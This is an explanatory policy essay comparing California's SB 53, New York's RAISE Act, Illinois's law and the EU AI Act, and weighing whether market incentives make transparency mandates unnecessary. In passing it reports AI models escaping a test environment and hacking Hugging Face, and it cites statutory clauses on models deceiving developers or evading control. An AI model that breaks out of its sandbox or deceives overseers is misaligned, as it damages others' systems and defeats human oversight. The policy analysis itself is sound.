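# Transparency laws for frontier AI: what they cost developers, and whether voluntary incentives are enough without them

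## What the transparency laws require and whom they cover

Transparency laws for frontier AI require developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, describe each new model when they release it, and report serious incidents to the authorities. California enacted the first such law in the United States in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed closely similar laws. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes overlapping duties on developers who offer their models in Europe. The American laws require companies to disclose their safety practices but largely let them decide what those practices are.

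All three states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining a thousand trillion operations per second, would need nearly four months to perform that many. The count includes later rounds of training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after its first training run has ended.

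Only a handful of companies can pay for computing on this scale, and they learn what their models can do before anyone else does. They test for dangerous abilities, often on versions that nobody outside the company has used. They hold the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's outputs. They also use new models internally, where outsiders see very little. Outside researchers can probe the public version of a model but cannot see tests that the developer keeps private. California's legislators cited this imbalance among their reasons for acting. In the law's opening findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, they acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but added that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

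### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt went well beyond disclosure. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to have safety protocols and a full shutdown capability before they began training a model. It would also have required yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank.

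Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked for an approach based more firmly on evidence of what AI systems can do. He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose final report of June 2025 recommended more transparency and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out those recommendations. An analysis for the California Legislature described the new bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement, the duties before training and the audits. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

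### Whom SB 53 covers, and against what

SB 53 has two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory controlled by a rich parent company counts as large. Companies that only use, host or build products on other people's models are not frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) makes this point about New York's matching definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether the legislature should change these definitions.

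Nearly all the duties concern catastrophic risk, which has a narrow definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than one billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
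- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The definition also excludes information already public elsewhere in similar form, and the lawful activity of the federal government. Most everyday complaints about AI, such as biased decisions, small frauds or a chatbot that harms one user, are therefore outside SB 53.

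### What SB 53 requires

The longest document is the frontier AI framework, which only large developers must write. It has to describe how the company:

- sets and tests the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- applies safeguards once a model reaches them
- reviews those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- uses outside assessors
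- protects unreleased weights from theft
- responds to critical safety incidents
- makes sure its own staff follow the framework
- draws on national, international and industry standards
- decides when to update the framework, and when a changed model needs a new report
- manages the risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

SB 53 prescribes these subjects but lets the company decide what to say about them. It sets no level of danger at which a developer must stop and mandates no particular test, as Gluck points out in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. But the developer must implement and comply with the framework it writes, and the state can fine it for a breach. This is the main way SB 53 regulates conduct as well as paperwork. The requirement is limited because the company can rewrite the framework without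 official approval. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic report is short and lists the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their framework. The enacted text requires these summaries only from large developers, although the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer lists them as required of all frontier developers. A developer can put all of this in a system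 card or model card, the technical description that many companies already publish with a release.

A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a separate, confidential summary of "any assessment" it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The summary is due every three months, unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule.

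The duty to report critical safety incidents falls on all frontier developers, and it covers less than the name suggests. These are the reportable events:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model and the model causes death or bodily injury.
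- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone is harmed. As worded, the clause on theft does not require a developer whose weights were stolen to report anything until somebody is hurt. A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports.

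The public will see very little of this second group of documents. California's public records law exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly anonymized and aggregated report on incidents. Developers may also redact parts of the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, but no clause gives a state office routine access to it.

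SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

The whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", meaning staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Only California's general whistleblower law protects other staff. A frontier developer may not punish or contractually silence a covered employee for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. It must also tell covered employees their rights. Large developers must run an anonymous internal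 reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from any officer or director accused in it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

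Under SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty of up to one million dollars per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers don't face this penalty, even for duties they share with large ones. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

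### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version was much tougher than SB 53. It banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 only after the legislature had agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Summaries written before the amendment may therefore not describe the current law accurately. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of SB 53 almost word for word, including the definitions, the topics the framework must cover and the contents of the transparency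 report.

New York's RAISE Act still differs from California's law in several ways. A developer in New York must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. That office can write rules and add reporting requirements, a power that California did not give its agency. Large developers must file a disclosure statement that names their owners and contacts, renew it every two years, and share the office's running costs. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower chapter, and it exempts universities that do academic research.

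New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state was still preparing to administer and enforce it in late 2026. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that the oversight office got its first full-time employee in September. The office opened registration in November, with filings due by 1 January, according to *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026). *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law a week later. The oversight office must publish a list of the large developers that register.

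Illinois requires an outside audit, one of several duties in SB 1047 that California left out of SB 53. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's framework and disclosure rules. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that companies consider a trial audit first.

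The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements do not apply until 1 January 2028. During the first year, a large developer's transparency report must therefore summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. In practice, developers will use the framework they wrote for California. Dougherty (2026) reported that state lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls their laws a de facto national standard, though federal efforts to override such state laws could change that.

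The EU's AI Act requires developers to act on risk as well as disclose information. It covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and it presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. There is no revenue test. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

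Signatories to the Code's safety chapter write a framework and a detailed report on each model, and give both to the European AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office therefore receives more information than the American states do, though the European public may see less than Californians. Unlike SB 53, the Code also requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, even if nobody has been injured. They must do so within five days.

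| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations (presumption) |
| Revenue line for full duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
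| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office |
| Outside checks | Disclose any role of outside evaluators | Same as California | Yearly compliance audit | Code: outside model evaluations, with exceptions |
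| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### One release, document by document

Tamarack is a hypothetical developer that had $2 billion in revenue in 2026 and has signed the EU's Code. On 1 March 2027 it releases a model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, to customers across the United States and Europe. It has no earlier model on the European market. Tamarack must produce the following documents.

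Before the release:

1. **The frontier AI framework**, on its website. California and New York require it, and one text can serve both. Tamarack also sends an unredacted framework that meets the Code to the European AI Office within five business days of confirming it.
2. **Disclosure statements** to New York and Illinois, with ownership details and contacts, along with its share of each office's costs. New York requires renewal every two years and Illinois every year.
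3. **A notification to the European Commission**, within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 operations.
4. **A notice of whistleblower rights** to covered employees under the California and Illinois laws, either on permanent display or in writing once a year. Tamarack must also have the anonymous channel running.

At the release:

5. **The transparency report**, with the basic facts about the model and the summaries of risk assessments. Tamarack can make it part of the system card. Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format.
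6. **The Code's model report** to the European AI Office, which explains in more detail why Tamarack considers the risks acceptable.
7. **The EU's general paperwork for such models**: technical documentation for the regulator, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.
8. **An explanation of any redactions** in the documents it publishes under the state laws. It keeps the unredacted versions for five years.

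After the release:

9. **Summaries of internal-use risk assessments** to the responsible offices in California, New York and Illinois, every three months unless a different schedule applies. At the default pace that is twelve filings a year, though the same summary could presumably go to all three.
10. **A revised framework with a justification**, within 30 days of any material change.
11. **The Illinois audit report**, from 2028, in a redacted public copy with a summary.

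Only if something goes wrong:

12. **Incident reports.** If there is imminent risk of death or serious injury, Tamarack alerts the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's office, and both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois, must hear within 72 hours, and California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The European AI Office must have a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

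Tamarack would have to produce most of these documents even in a year with no releases, because they are required of the company itself or due on a set schedule. Under SB 53 alone, an uneventful release adds one new document, the transparency report, plus a note on redactions if there are any.

If Tamarack had earned 50 million dollars in 2026 and had no larger affiliate, it would have far fewer obligations in the United States. It would still have to publish the basic transparency report without the risk summaries, explain any redactions, notify covered employees of their rights and report critical safety incidents. It would not need a framework, internal-use summaries, registration or an audit. Its European obligations would stay the same.

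## The argument that developers already have reason enough to avoid catastrophe

One argument against the transparency laws is that a company like Tamarack would work hard to prevent a catastrophe even if no law required it to disclose anything. If one happened, its owners would lose their money, its customers would leave, victims would sue, and its staff would suffer the consequences along with everyone else. On this view, a law requiring the company to be careful would mostly add cost.

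Opponents usually make only parts of this argument, alongside other complaints. NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups, including the Chamber of Progress and the R Street Institute, asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047. They called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical" and preferred laws that punish people who misuse AI to laws on how companies build it. NVCA (2024), the trade association of American venture capital firms, predicted burdens "without proportional safety benefits".

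SB 53 dropped much of what these groups disliked, but several still opposed it. A July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly listed the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed the bill unless it was amended. In New York, the Chamber of Progress told Governor Hochul that the RAISE Act lacked "a concrete benefit to public welfare", according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety", though it wanted a national standard rather than no rules.

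These statements make sense only if developers would be about as safe without the law. The best argument that they would be has six premises.

### 1. A catastrophe would destroy the company

Most of a frontier developer's value comes from expected future profits, which it will earn only if customers trust it and governments let it operate. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Its shareholders could lose most of that value after one disaster.

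A safety incident can be expensive for a developer even when it does little harm. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI. The incident injured nobody and did little economic damage. OpenAI still paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

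A company cannot lose more than it is worth, but a catastrophe can cost other people far more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with worse to follow. A defender of the premise can answer that managers who already face ruin don't need a larger threat to be careful. That seems right for a company that thinks disaster is likely, but the answer is weaker for one that sees a small chance of disaster and a large reward for being first, and formal models can estimate how much weaker.

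### 2. Customers, investors, insurers and staff would punish carelessness sooner

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice it is known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that once a few candidates have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and calls the whole process a "Race to the Top".

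His sister and co-founder Daniela Amodei has made the point about customers more bluntly. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes her as saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product'". Insurers could add to the pressure by raising premiums or refusing cover, and investors could ask for a higher return.

But buyers mainly care about harm to themselves. A bank wants a model that does not leak its clients' data. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that will not help a stranger make a pathogen, because neither the bank nor the developer would bear the harm. Dario Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", but argues that the race to the top is a powerful counterweight and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Anthropic may be a poor guide to the rest of the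 industry, since it has marketed itself on safety from the beginning.

### 3. Courts can already award damages

People injured by a developer's carelessness can sue, and the prospect of paying damages should make the developer careful. People who misuse a model can also be prosecuted. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, pointed out to Senator Wiener that federal law already punishes people who make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. It argued that repeating those prohibitions for AI would bring "little marginal benefit".

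In the same letter, Andreessen Horowitz, a leading critic of SB 1047, conceded, awkwardly for its case, that "developer liability under existing tort law is limited", because software contracts usually prevent customers from suing in negligence for purely financial losses. It was replying to Wiener, the bill's author, who had defended the bill partly on the ground that developers already faced liability under existing law.

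Even with this concession, someone injured in an attack that a model made possible could still bring a claim, because that person never signed a contract with the developer and the loss is physical. It would be harder to show that the developer caused the injury when a criminal carried out the attack. NetChoice and its co-signatories would blame the criminal. They quoted members of Congress who thought it unreasonable "to expect developers to completely control what end users do". That may be fair to developers, but it weakens the incentive argument, because a developer that pays less for its users' crimes also saves less money by preventing them.

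### 4. Founders and employees would suffer the disaster too

Unlike a factory owner who can live upwind of the factory's pollution, an AI developer could not avoid the effects of an engineered pandemic or of an AI system that has escaped all human control. For the very worst outcomes, a developer's private interest is therefore close to the public's, and a rational and well-informed developer would not race towards them.

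AI workers do seem to want to avoid catastrophe. In July 2026, 1,134 AI insiders asked the US government for a way to slow the AI race. One of them, a Google DeepMind employee, explained why they turned to the government. The employee thought only the leading companies were in a position to slow down, and asked, in a remark quoted by The Next Web, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" Individuals' wish to survive does little to restrain a company that expects its rivals to go ahead anyway.

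The premise also applies to only some of the harms the laws address, because the founders would almost certainly survive an event that barely met California's definition of a catastrophe.

Those who think developers already have reason enough to avoid catastrophe can reply that the remaining problem is lack of knowledge. Developers may misjudge how dangerous a model is, but a law can't increase their desire to survive. This is a good reply, but I think it also supports disclosure, which those who make it may not like. To judge the danger better, developers need more information, including information about other companies' accidents.

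### 5. Leading firms wrote safety frameworks before any law made them

Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. The framework grew out of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that Microsoft and fifteen other AI companies made in May 2024 with government backing. Publishing a framework reassures governments and customers, and it makes a rival without one look careless. According to Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, Anthropic argued for SB 53 by saying it would formalize what leading companies already did.

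A company can drop a voluntary commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who championed the RAISE Act in New York, told Transformer that companies had failed to live up to the spirit of promises they made to the White House in 2023.

Opponents can respond that the statute has nearly the same weakness, a point also made by people who want more regulation. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, noted that a company can discard a commitment under SB 53 "simply by publishing an updated policy". SB 53 still differs in that the company must publicly justify the change, and the state can fine it for breaking the old policy until it publishes the new one.

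### 6. Engineering practice moves faster than statute

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, made this case for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He was responding to an early draft of the RAISE Act, which was more burdensome than the final law and still included outside audits. He observed that leading companies had begun to put safeguards around the model, using content filters, human oversight and real-time monitoring, while the bill focused on making the model itself safe. He concluded that "the market is already outpacing the regulatory framework".

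The Hugging Face incident gives his argument some support. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but the hack fell outside its reporting rules. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

But practice lagged as well, since OpenAI tightened its monitoring of models in training and testing after two of them had escaped. A transparency mandate also goes out of date more slowly than the bill Rinehart criticized, because it lists the subjects a developer must write about and leaves the methods open. Opponents have a stronger case against the definition of a critical safety incident. Legislators wrote the list of such incidents into the statute in 2025, and within a year the most alarming event in the industry fell outside it.

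### Being safe, telling people, and what a mandate adds

People who make the incentive argument often run three claims together:

- **Incentives to be safe suffice.** Without a law, developers would take enough care.
- **Incentives to disclose suffice.** Without a law, developers would tell outsiders enough to judge that care.
- **A mandate adds nothing.** A law would change neither how careful developers are nor how much they tell.

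The six premises mostly support the claim about safety. They give much less support to the claim about disclosure, and some count against it. A company that fears lawsuits has reason to reduce risk, but also to avoid publishing documents that a plaintiff could use. A company that fears losing customers will try to prevent near misses, but may try to hide any that occur. Encode (2025), an advocacy group that supported SB 53, was willing to grant that companies were managing these risks themselves, but objected that nothing required them to tell the public how.

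The claim about safety also depends on disclosure more than its defenders tend to admit. Recruits, customers, investors and insurers can punish a developer only for what they know about. Amodei's recruits could praise a practice to a rival company because Anthropic had made it known. Someone who trusts market pressure therefore has a reason to want compulsory disclosure.

Anthropic took roughly this position when it endorsed SB 53. It warned that without the law, labs "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs", and it valued the law for creating a level playing field on disclosure.

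In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, opposed rules on how companies develop models because he expected such rules to concentrate power in a few firms. But he approved of disclosure rules that give people who use a model the information they need, and he wanted anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to have to say so. His position shows that someone can reject a safety mandate and accept a disclosure mandate, though his reasons had little to do with trusting developers' motives.

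A company could also be completely candid and still unsafe. ARI noted that SB 53 would let a developer announce that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risk because it thinks the risk is unimportant.

The claim that a mandate adds nothing is the hardest to defend, because it has to be true of every company in every year. Even if most developers are careful and open, a law could still bind one that is not, or hold a careful one to its plan when money runs short. Bores made this argument for the RAISE Act, saying in a passage quoted by Rinehart that most companies would have to change little and that the point was to remove any "economic incentive to cut corners".

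A narrower claim, that a state law would duplicate developers' other commitments, is easier to accept. Lehane (2025), writing to Newsom as OpenAI's head of global affairs, made this argument when he asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The Code of Practice helps companies comply with a European statute, so he was not arguing that market incentives alone are enough.

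### Who has changed position

OpenAI has changed its position the most. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, while IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, citing Politico, found no public opposition from OpenAI or Meta.

On 21 August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organization's security. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wrote that AI's growing role in AI research "demands more than voluntary commitments" and asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting. He also endorsed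 four California bills, and said OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

Microsoft's shift is smaller, because it had been publishing proposals for governing AI since 2023. Its February 2025 framework rested on voluntary commitments, but its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote that industry standards "aren't enough on their own", according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

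Anthropic backed compulsory disclosure in 2025 and now wants much broader regulation. In November 2026 Amodei outlined federal legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and outside evaluators working inside each company. It would also limit how fast companies may let AI improve itself and regulate how quickly the most capable models advance. He had said in September that he changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do.

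These conversions are easy to overinterpret, because a company that wanted only to burden its rivals might publish much the same essays. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals could build a "moat" against smaller competitors, but that the protections might also be necessary. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei was calling for restraint while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

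OpenAI's decision to pause its own training is better evidence than anything it has published, and it partly favours the incentive argument, since SB 53 did not require the pause. The companies' requests for binding rules count against that argument, because they suggest that developers do not trust one another's incentives, even where they trust their own. Most of what the companies now ask for, such as testing and limits on development, goes beyond transparency, so their change of mind is more relevant to whether incentives to be safe are enough than to whether a disclosure law is worth having.

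Others have not changed their position. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) argued for light-touch federal regulation on behalf of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The technology commentator Ben Lorica still prefers to govern AI through existing laws in each industry (Lorica, 2026, *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*). In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, Johnston (2026), a critic of the firm, wrote that it helped launch a $100 million political fund and pushed successfully for an executive order against state AI laws.

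Support for federal pre-emption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws, is weak evidence that someone still believes the incentive argument. A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would block state rules on model development for three years and set up a federal framework in their place. People could support it because they trust developers and want to get rid of SB 53, or because they distrust developers and hope for stricter rules from Washington.

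## The argument that reporting duties are burdensome and bureaucratic

Someone can think that reporting duties waste developers' time even if they doubt that developers have enough reason to be careful. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, made roughly this argument in a letter to the California Assembly on 21 August 2025. It shared SB 53's goal of safe development and did not argue that market pressure would be enough, but it objected that the bill created an "extremely prescriptive and complex regulatory regime".

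Legislators amended the bill two weeks later, and Newsom signed the amended version. Several of the letter's objections therefore concern wording that never became law.

### What developers must write and publish

The August bill required a "safety and security protocol" with ten detailed pieces of information, including the developer's testing procedures, how it checked that safeguards worked, and how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments. A July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), shows that the bill then required such descriptions "in specific detail". The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), still lists ten topics but requires the developer to describe only how it "approaches" each one, and reproducibility is no longer among them. The law still dictates which topics developers must cover,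 which is a mild kind of prescription.

The Business Software Alliance also wanted California to regulate high-risk uses instead of large models, since the same model might help run a hospital or suggest a recipe. It added that business customers often have their own security experts. Legislators did not adopt this approach, and I think they were right for the harms SB 53 covers. A hospital's security team can do little about a stranger who uses the same model to design a pathogen, but the developer can test for that ability before release. The objection would be much stronger against a law on biased hiring or faulty diagnosis, where the danger depends on how a customer uses the model.

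According to the letter, the definitions were also unworkable, because it was unclear how anyone could measure whether a model would "materially contribute" to deaths, and "assist in" a cyberattack covered too much. The September amendments kept "materially contribute" but removed assistance with cyberattacks, leaving only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The remaining vagueness does little harm in the framework, where each developer sets its own thresholds, but it matters more when a developer has to decide whether an event is a reportable incident. The amendments also added a new judgment to that decision, since a model's deception of its developer now counts as an incident only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

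Another worry was that published protocols would help attackers. The letter did not mention that the July bill already let developers redact material to protect cybersecurity and public safety. In September, legislators also changed the bill so that companies would file assessments of internal use confidentially with the state instead of publishing them on their websites.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet called quarterly reports unnecessary and feared that criminals or foreign adversaries would get hold of them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (11 September 2025). They also wanted the law to exempt sensitive information altogether, so that developers would not have to justify each redaction. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to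 staff who need the information, but sets no particular security standard. The concern about state security is reasonable, though a summary written by the developer should be far less useful to a thief than the files on the developer's own servers.

The Business Software Alliance had a good case against mandatory audits. California's August bill would have required them from 2030, and the group pointed out that no comprehensive standards existed for auditing an AI system and that auditors would need access to trade secrets. Legislators dropped the requirement. Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement that starts in 2028, although California had chosen 2030 to give the audit industry time to grow.

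An Illinois auditor must check compliance, which is easier than certifying that a model is safe. But even a competent auditor has little to check if the framework is loosely written, and the auditor's access to unredacted documents leaves the confidentiality problem unsolved.

### A clerical error under two definitions

The Business Software Alliance argued that the bill would cause over-reporting, using the example of a clerical error that briefly gives an employee access to a model's weights. Suppose an administrator at Tamarack adds the wrong name to a permissions list, which lets an engineer open the weights of an unreleased model for one afternoon. The engineer doesn't change or copy anything, and the administrator corrects the list that evening.

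Under the August definition, a critical safety incident included any "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" the weights, with no exception for short or harmless access. A lawyer might argue that access granted by mistake was still authorized, but a cautious company would treat it as unauthorized. Tamarack would have had 15 days to report the mistake to the attorney general. If every developer reported all such mistakes, officials would have more trouble finding the serious cases.

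Under the final definition, as amended in September, the access must result in death or bodily injury. The engineer's access hurt nobody, so Tamarack has nothing to report and the letter's example no longer applies.

It also goes too far by exempting theft along with harmless slips. If the engineer had copied the weights and sold them to a foreign government, only the August wording would have required a report before anyone was hurt. Legislators could have exempted brief, accidental access and kept theft in the definition.

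Legislators narrowed the list of reportable events in two other ways. The August version covered loss of control that damaged property, while the final version covers it only when it causes death or bodily injury. The older wording might have covered the Hugging Face hack. Legislators also deleted a duty to report when a model first reached a danger threshold in the developer's own protocol. Developers would have had to file these reports even when there had been no accident, but the state would have learned that a model had become dangerous before it hurt anyone.

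### Writing reports during an emergency

The Business Software Alliance warned that the 15-day deadline would pull staff away from an unfolding incident to write about it. It also asked whether the 15 days would start when a company suspects an incident, reasonably believes one has happened, or confirms it. The enacted California law still counts from "discovering" the incident, which leaves that question open.

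The report is short. It must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. The law does not require a finished investigation, and the developer can file an amended report when it learns more. This largely addresses the three trade associations' complaint that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days.

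Under New York's RAISE Act, the reporting period starts when a developer reasonably believes a safety incident has occurred, but it lasts only 72 hours. Developers that want a clear starting point may still find that deadline too short.

The trade associations also complained about a million-dollar fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. Legislators had already cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and tied the amount to severity, so a minor mistake should not bring the full penalty, but they did not grant the correction period. Such a period would make more sense for a missing web page or a late update than for a concealed incident, since the public may have needed the warning during those 60 days.

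### Small firms, changing technology and empty documents

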